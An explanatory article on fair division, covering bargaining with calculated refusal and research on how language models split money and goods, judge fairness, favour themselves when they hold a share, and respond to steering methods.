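*Nonexploited Bargaining*, a 2017 post in the series *Cooperative Oracles*, states the idea mathematically. Each agent has a "fair set" of all the outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited. The agents choose an outcome that is in every agent's fair set and is Pareto optimal among the outcomes they share, meaning that no other shared outcome would make one agent better off without making another worse off.

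Whatever the others do, each agent must have some response that would leave it feeling unexploited, and these responses must not change abruptly when the others change their behaviour slightly. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the agents' sets overlap, for any number of agents, so at least one combination of behaviours leaves none of them feeling exploited.

One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 2. Each agent thinks that it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit by which it falls short of 1.1, it wants the other to get 0.1 less than 0.8. If both end up with the same payoff u, then

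u = 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − u),

which gives u = 0.77. Both agents wanted 1.1 and could have had 1 each by always cooperating. Their self-serving standards cost them about a quarter of that, but they still do far better than the zero they would get from mutual defection.

The procedure gives little protection to an agent with weak standards. If one agent accepts any outcome as fair as long as it cooperates, and the other objects only to getting less than its partner, the cooperative agent could get any payoff from −1 to 1. All these outcomes are Pareto optimal, and the procedure has no rule for choosing among them.

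#### Who decides what is fair?

Yudkowsky deliberately leaves this question open. He assumes that each agent already has a "magical" definition of the fair outcome and asks only how to act on it. The method therefore doesn't determine whether 12 or 10 is right. It ensures that neither contributor gains by exaggerating, which should make honest agents' views easier to compare, but two sincere agents could keep losing part of the pot indefinitely.

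A reader asked Yudkowsky whether an agent in a larger group should accept a deal that gives some members more than is fair at the expense of others. The formal version guarantees that an acceptable outcome exists, but whether an agent accepts such a deal still depends on its fair set.

The other side must also believe that the refusals are real. Yudkowsky's agents can read each other's source code. Ordinary agents see only acceptances and refusals, and would need many deals to tell 83% from 95%. Language models are unlikely to follow the method without help. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models accepted most offers, while Bayesian agents, which calculate their best move from probabilities, often refused. A designer could have ordinary code calculate the probability and make the random draw, and leave the conversation to the model.

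### What each approach requires

| | Shared institution | Norm-adaptive agents | Calculated refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rules | Everyone accepts the same procedures for voting and enforcement | The agents' lists have at least one principle in common | The agents need not agree on what is fair |
| Trust | Officials apply the rules, and members report breaches | Partners do not take advantage of flexibility | Each side believes that the other will really refuse |
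| Knowledge of the other agent | A record of what it gave, asked for and took | Its rewards, and which principle its behaviour fits | What the deal is worth to it, and what it gets if the deal fails |
| Main cost | Monitoring and administration | Giving way to rigid partners | Lost deals |

An institution works well for agents that will share a resource for a long time but poorly for two agents that meet once, because its unequal rounds even out only if members stay. Norm-adaptive agents need no officials, but their owners have to anticipate which fairness principles the agents will encounter. Calculated refusal requires the least agreement in advance, but it wastes the most when both sides sincerely disagree about what is fair.

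A designer could also combine the last two. In the B and S game, suppose agent 1 always chooses B and agent 2 thinks that 2 each is fair. A flexible agent 2 would always choose B too, and agent 1 would get 4 every time. If agent 2 instead chose B just under half the time and S otherwise, agent 1 would average slightly less than 2 and gain nothing by being rigid. Agent 2 would average only about 0.5, half of what it gets by always choosing B, so the policy is worthwhile only if it persuades enough future partners to be flexible.

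## How do language models divide things between others?

A designer who lets a language model allocate something leaves the choice of fairness rule partly to the model. Four recent studies seem to disagree about which rule models apply, but their tasks differed so much that the results conflict less than they seem to. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) found that models gave less weight to equal outcomes than people did. *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) found that models told to be fair mostly raised total welfare. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that models set a higher bar for fairness than people did and looked after themselves more. *EVENS* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that models favoured equality.

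| Study | The model's task | What is at stake | Does the model get a share? | Do contributions come up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Khanna | Propose an allocation or pick one from a menu | Items, sometimes with money | In a few cases | No |
| Cookson and colleagues | Assign every item | Items | No | No |
| Han and colleagues | Accept or reject a share, or swap it | Items | Yes | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Judge whether a described treatment is fair | Jobs, education and other benefits | No | In some cases |

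Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

### Splitting money

In the dictator game, one player splits a sum of money with another, who cannot refuse. People give away about 28% on average. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on the game, with ten wordings of the instructions and ten repetitions of each. Most models typically gave half. When they didn't split the money equally, they usually gave more than half, though Qwen 2.5 7B kept more for itself fairly often. A model gives up nothing by being generous here, since it has no use for ten imaginary dollars.

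The results also depended on details that should not matter much. A system prompt gives a model standing instructions before the user's message. Replacing a one-line system prompt with a long one written for DeepSeek or Grok made Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 Mini more generous, while one written for Claude had little effect. Gemini gave away a larger fraction of larger sums, whereas people give a smaller fraction. Gemini was also far more generous with "BTC" than with "Bitcoin", though both names refer to the same currency. Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an equal split throughout.

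Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, studied what people consider appropriate when a model divides money for someone. They asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate all eleven ways of splitting £10 in whole pounds. About half rated the splits as a person's decisions, and the rest as decisions a person had delegated to a model. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating, which encouraged them to report the shared norm rather than just their own opinion.

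Both groups rated the equal split as the most appropriate. But participants rated eight of the eleven splits, including the equal split, as less appropriate when a model chose them. The equal split's rating fell by 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1, less than a third of the distance between neighbouring answers. Since even an equal split lost approval, some participants probably objected to delegating the choice to a model at all.

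In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated refusals in the ultimatum game. They found it about as appropriate for a model to refuse an offer on someone's behalf as for the person to do so. An agent that refuses unfair offers for its owner, as in the method of calculated refusal, would therefore not seem inappropriate. Participants also found it more acceptable to refuse a model's offer than a person's, but the difference was significant only for offers of more than half, so it is weak evidence that people want to punish models for low offers.

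### Equal value and freedom from envy

Items are harder to divide than money because people value them differently and the items can't be split. In an example from Hosseini and Khanna, person 1 values three items at 45, 20 and 35, and person 2 values the same items at 35, 40 and 25.

| Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Value to each | What the allocation achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 3 | Item 1 | 35 and 35 | Equal value |
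| Item 1 | Item 2 | 45 and 40 | No envy |
| Item 1 | Items 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 | The best result for the worse-off person |
| Items 1 and 3 | Item 2 | 80 and 40 | The largest total |

An allocation is equitable if it makes the values people place on their own shares as equal as possible. This extends equal division to things that people value differently. An allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. The equitable allocation in the table is not envy-free, because person 1 would prefer item 1. It also leaves item 2 unused, and both people would be better off with shares they value at 45 and 40. A model that rejects the equitable allocation may therefore still be taking fairness into account.

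Hosseini and Khanna gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten such problems from a 2007 questionnaire study by Herreiner and Puppe, and ran each problem 100 times per model. One problem had a single perfectly equal allocation, which met no other fairness or efficiency standard. People chose it more than any other answer, in 32.6% of responses, but GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. Claude's proposals were envy-free more often than people's (51.1% versus 43.8%), partly because it tended to give each person one favourite item and discard the rest.

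Another problem adds 5 units of money to three items.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person gets the item with their own number, the values are 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to person 2 brings everyone to 45, but person 3 would still rather have item 1. Giving it to person 3 instead removes the envy but leaves values of 45, 40 and 50. People chose the equal solution 55.1% of the time and the envy-free one 12.7% of the time. GPT-4o found the equal solution in 8% of attempts and never proposed the envy-free one. Gemini proposed the equal solution 2% of the time and the envy-free one 4% of the time. Claude and Llama never proposed either.

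In another problem, everyone valued the items identically. All the models except GPT-4o split the money equally, which left the totals unequal. For example, if one person has an item worth 60, another has one worth 40, and there are 20 units of money to divide, an equal split leaves them with 70 and 50. Giving all the money to the second person leaves both with 60. Splitting money equally, which produces equality in the dictator game, can therefore preserve inequality when people already hold different amounts.

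#### Choosing from a menu

Some models were much better at recognising an equal allocation than at finding one. Hosseini and Khanna listed four or five allocations for each of five problems and asked for the fairest. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude did so more than 70% of the time in all but one. Both also mostly chose the least unequal option when the list contained very unequal allocations. The list did not help Gemini and Llama, which picked the perfectly equal option less than 2% of the time.

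The models' explanations suggest why an open answer is harder. The models often gave out items one at a time to people who valued them highly. This tends to produce a large total value and sometimes avoids envy, but it rarely gives everyone equal value. To find an equal allocation, a model may have to compare many combinations. There are 729 ways to divide six items among three people, even if every item must be given out. So GPT-4o and Claude appeared indifferent to equality at least partly because they had difficulty searching for equal allocations.

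### Total welfare at the expense of fairness

Cookson and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a much larger set of random problems, typically with five people and 15 items. They asked the models for a fair allocation without defining fairness.

Indivisible items cannot always be divided without envy, so the main measure was a weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one good (EF1). It allows envy that would disappear if one item were removed from the other person's share. Suppose you value your own share at 30 and someone else's at 70, and the best item in theirs is worth 20 to you. Without that item, their share is worth 50 to you, so your score is 30/50, or 60%. The score for the whole allocation is the lowest score for any pair of people, capped at 100%. It is zero if one person gets nothing they value while another gets several items the first person wants.

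The table compares the models with an ordinary program that maximises Nash welfare, the product of everyone's values.

| | Average EF1 score | Total value, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 94% |
| Nash welfare program | 100% | 86% |

The models' divisions achieved 6 to 8 percentage points more total value than the program's but were at least 64 points less fair. For example, two teams might divide four identical machines that one team values at 30 each and the other at 20. Giving all four to the first team yields the maximum total value of 120 but leaves the second team with nothing. Giving each team two yields 100, or 83% of the maximum, and neither team envies the other.

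The models' fairness scores fell as people's total values diverged, while total welfare stayed high. Giving each item to whoever reports the highest value also encourages people to exaggerate, since the second team could get all the machines by reporting 40. One defence is to make everyone's values add up to the same total, as Spliddit, a website for dividing goods, does. The models were considerably fairer on real cases from Spliddit, but they were also fairer there than on random problems with equal totals, so equal totals explain only part of the improvement.

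The models' choices changed little when the people were described as siblings dividing heirlooms or as teams sharing machines. The number of items mattered more. When there were as many items as people, the models were more likely to give each person one, even if this reduced the total.

These results resemble Hosseini and Khanna's, and difficulty with the search may again be part of the reason. Cookson and colleagues told the models to return only the allocation, with no reasoning. A model that has to assign 15 items this way may just give each item to the person with the highest number for it, even if it would rate another allocation as fairer after working through the alternatives.

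### When the model has a stake

Han and colleagues gave models the role of someone who receives a share. They reused questions that 150 people had already answered, in which four pirates divide ten items. In one question, the whole treasure is worth $236 to the model, and it receives items worth $73, which is more than a quarter of the total ($59). Fair-division theorists call an allocation "proportional" if everyone gets at least an equal fraction of the total by their own valuation. This is unrelated to proportional reward because it doesn't take anyone's contribution into account.

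Han and colleagues sometimes asked whether the share was acceptable and sometimes whether the model wanted to swap with another pirate. They treated a refusal to swap as a judgment that the share was fair. The table shows the percentage of shares that people and some of the models judged fair. The two middle columns cover a narrower set of allocations than the last two.

| | Only own share visible | All shares visible | Asked if acceptable | Asked about swapping |
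|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 86 | 73 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 77 | 73 | 58 | 36 |
| Phi-4 14B | 36 | 69 | 63 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33 | 14 | 25 | 46 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33 | 19 | 30 | 26 |

Most models usually accepted envy-free allocations, but they were much less likely than people to accept allocations that met only weaker standards such as EF1. The most advanced reasoning models became even stricter when they could see that someone else had a better share. More capable models did not match people's answers more often. Phi-4's answers matched those of the corresponding person 67% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 55% for DeepSeek-R1.

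A model can be strict about envy and still tolerate inequality. If one person values two items at 90 and 10, and another values them at 45 and 55, each can take their favourite without envying the other, although the first gets a value of 90 and the second only 55. Han and colleagues also told the models what every visible share was worth to them, so the models could check for envy by comparing four numbers. Cookson and colleagues' models had to build an allocation with little envy from scratch, which is much harder.

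The evidence of self-interest comes mainly from the swaps. When a swap benefited both sides, every model took it more than 80% of the time, while people took it less than half the time. Many people made swaps that helped the other pirate and left themselves worse off, but most models never did. Phi-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also more likely than people to make swaps that benefited only themselves.

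Some of this is due to the question itself. Someone may want a better share without thinking their own is unfair, and people's fairness rate also fell sharply when the question was about swapping. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models. When the models saw only their own share, 75–100% of their answers rested mainly on whether it reached a quarter of the total. When asked about swapping, they reasoned mainly about their own payoff in 65–97% of answers, unless the allocation was envy-free. An agent may therefore apply a different standard of fairness when asked "Do you want to trade?" than when asked "Is this acceptable?"

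When Hosseini and Khanna made the model one of the recipients, it sometimes favoured itself and sometimes sacrificed its own share. People's answers to the same kind of problem did not change significantly when they became recipients.

### Equality, equity and unchosen traits

Chen and colleagues found that models favour equality, but on a different question. They asked models whether it was fair to treat two people in a certain way, given some fact about them. Four legal experts chose 11 traits that anti-discrimination law protects, such as race, gender and disability, and found 33 real situations in which those traits mattered. The researchers put the resulting 333 questions to GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Kimi and GLM-4-Flash.

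In this study, equality means ignoring such traits, and equity means giving more to someone whom they put at a disadvantage. For example, giving a disabled and a non-disabled candidate the same time in an exam is equality, while giving the disabled candidate extra time is equity. These definitions differ from the terms' earlier meanings. The study has separate categories for equal division and for giving more to the person who performs better. Adams's equity, in which rewards match inputs, is closer to the performance category.

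GPT-4o, Llama and Kimi accepted equality as fair significantly more often than equity, which here means compensating for disadvantage. GLM-4-Flash accepted both at similar rates, but it also tended to accept discrimination, perhaps because it answered "yes" by default. These results don't show how the models would divide a pot, so they don't contradict the unequal allocations found in other tasks.

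### Merit, luck and effort

The three studies of item allocation included no information about who had earned what, so they cannot test proportional reward. Economists have studied this with people by asking impartial "spectators" to redistribute other people's pay. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025), pairs of workers encrypted text, and either performance or a coin flip decided the winner, who initially received all the pay. A spectator who knew how the winner had been chosen could then move up to $6 from the winner to the loser.

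People generally accept much more inequality when it comes from performance than when it comes from luck. Americans accept more inequality than Norwegians do in identical situations, but in both countries merit strongly affects how much inequality people accept, while the cost of redistributing has almost no effect. However, in a later version of the *Elites* paper, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) report that Ivy League MBA students left more inequality than the average American, whether it came from luck or merit, and responded much more strongly to the cost of redistributing. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024), in *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?*, discuss evidence that the Chinese public does not seem to distinguish between inequality from luck and inequality from merit.

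In *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, Harrs and Sterba (2025) used such games in the United States and five European countries to identify egalitarians, libertarians and meritocrats. The groups differed greatly in their support for taxes and transfers. Meritocrats' support depended strongly on whether they believed people earn success through merit. So two people who share a principle can still disagree about a division because they disagree about the facts.

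A model in *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution* (2022) makes the role of such beliefs explicit. Its spectator cannot see how much each worker did and tries to get as close as possible to a fair split. Suppose the spectator thinks the better worker deserves 70% and the other 30%. If the winner certainly did better, the loser should get 30%. After a coin flip, the loser is just as likely to have been the better worker, so the best choice is the average of 30% and 70%, which is 50%. If there is an 80% chance that the winner did better, the loser should get

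0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%.

A language model that overestimates merit would therefore give losers too little, even if it followed the right principle. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) suggests this could happen, because the models it tested tended to attribute success to effort or ability, and failure to luck or a difficult task. If one of them put the winner's chance of having done better at 95% when it was 80%, it would give the loser 32% instead of 38%.

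When explaining outcomes, the models also attributed them to personal causes more often for Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women than for men from the same groups. An allocator that relied on such explanations could reward the same work differently, which would violate equal treatment of equals.

The closest test of how models reward contribution used teams of two contestants trying to lift a box. Each contestant's strength and level of effort together determined the force they applied. Three language models and a group of people awarded the contestants bonuses. The models mostly rewarded force, while people gave more weight to how hard contestants had tried and how much harder they could have tried. Suppose one contestant has a strength of 10 and uses 30% of it, while another has a strength of 5 and uses 60%. Both apply a force of 3, so a rule based on force pays them equally, while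 a rule based on effort pays the weaker one twice as much. A model told to reward contribution may therefore reward output when its users mean effort.

### Do stated principles predict allocations?

A model's answers to a questionnaire may not predict how it will divide things. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave 20 models a questionnaire with separate scales for equality and proportionality, and compared their answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American respondents. Every model's answers, including those of the ten Chinese models, were closer to the Americans' than to the Chinese respondents'. This changed only slightly when the models answered in Chinese or posed as someone from China.

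The comparison used each respondent's relative priorities, so giving high ratings to everything did not affect the result. Leaving out the equality statements made the models less similar to people overall, which suggests that the models gave equality roughly the priority that people give it. The gap between Chinese and American respondents came mainly from the care scale, which measures concern about harm to others, rather than from equality or proportionality.

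Models that resembled people on the equality scale did not necessarily divide things as people do. The comparison included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rarely proposed equal allocations in Hosseini and Khanna's open-answer problems. This mismatch is not necessarily a contradiction, because most of the equality statements are about society at large and none requires the respondent to search for an allocation. The models' answers may also vary with the language, which is one reason Aksoy put every statement to each model 100 times in each of eight languages.

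Models' judgments of concrete moral scenes are also an unreliable guide to how they divide things. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models rate 116 short scenes. On average, the models judged breaches of fairness more harshly than a representative sample of Americans did. But a typical breach was a student copying answers in an exam, so this is evidence about cheating, not sharing. Kirgis also cites a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues, in which models' answers to an older moral questionnaire were inconsistent with their judgments of such scenes. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same result as a gap between abstract principles and concrete judgments.

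*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared how two models judged a stranger's statement with how much imaginary money they gave the stranger. The stranger had said either that a man who performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who performed surgery, or that both were equally likely to be doctors. Both models condemned the first statement. Claude gave nothing to the stranger who made it and 15 cents to the one who made the second, while GPT-4o gave them 14 and 15 cents. Claude's judgment predicted its payment but GPT-4o's hardly did, so a designer would need to test the allocations themselves.

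### Which attempts to steer models worked?

Stating the goal as mathematics was among the most effective methods. Cookson and colleagues first defined EF1 and asked for an allocation that met it. Fairness improved but still declined as people's total values diverged. They then presented the same requirement as an abstract puzzle, without mentioning fairness or the allocation of goods. Fairness scores for GPT-4o and Gemini then held steady as the totals diverged, apparently because nothing in the puzzle pointed to total welfare. Claude's answers still favoured total welfare.

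Telling a model to care about a principle had less effect. When Hosseini and Khanna told models to care about minimising inequality, GPT-4o minimised it in about 17% of its answers and the others almost never did. Instructions to avoid envy or help the worst-off person worked better for GPT-4o and Claude, but succeeded less than half the time. Models in the hospital debates similarly followed their assigned ethical theories only loosely.

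Step-by-step guidance had mixed results. Hosseini and Khanna showed models a solved example that listed the possible fair and efficient allocations. In one problem, this helped both GPT-4o and Claude find equal allocations that also did the most for the worst-off person. In a second problem, which involved money, it helped only GPT-4o. In a third, where equality and helping the worst-off person required different allocations, it helped neither. Chen and colleagues asked models to analyse the purpose of each treatment and the means used to achieve it. Kimi and GLM-4-Flash then accepted equity more often, but also discrimination, perhaps because the analysis helped them find excuses for it.

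Chen and colleagues also supplied models with relevant rules, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Laws and company policies that support equity made GPT-4o significantly more willing to accept equity as fair. Other rules had unintended effects:

- Laws on equality made GPT-4o, Llama and Kimi less likely to accept equal treatment as fair. The retrieved material included cases of reverse discrimination, which seems to have made the models suspicious of identical treatment.
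- Company rules that called for hiring strictly on merit made Llama, Kimi and GLM-4-Flash more willing to accept discrimination.

GLM-4-Flash accepted discrimination less often when it was allowed to answer "uncertain". The benefit is hard to judge because "uncertain" counted as a correct answer for every fair treatment and never as acceptance of discrimination, so a model that always answered "uncertain" would get a perfect score.

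Fine-tuning (further training on examples) was the least successful method. Han and colleagues trained Phi-4 and Gemma 3 27B on the human answers from their pirate questions. Phi-4 got better at judging whether a share was acceptable, but only because it gave the most common answer more often, whether or not the share was fair. Gemma's accuracy on the swap questions fell by more than 40%. The training data came from only 150 people, who often disagreed, so a larger dataset might work better.

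A designer can also leave the arithmetic to an ordinary program, as Cookson and colleagues suggest. For example, a model could read what three siblings have written about their parents' belongings, estimate how much each item is worth to each of them, and identify two items that are useful only as a pair. The siblings would check the estimates, and the program would find the allocation with the largest Nash welfare. Someone would still have to choose to maximize Nash welfare rather than give the siblings shares of equal value, and decide whether the sister who looked after their parents should get more.
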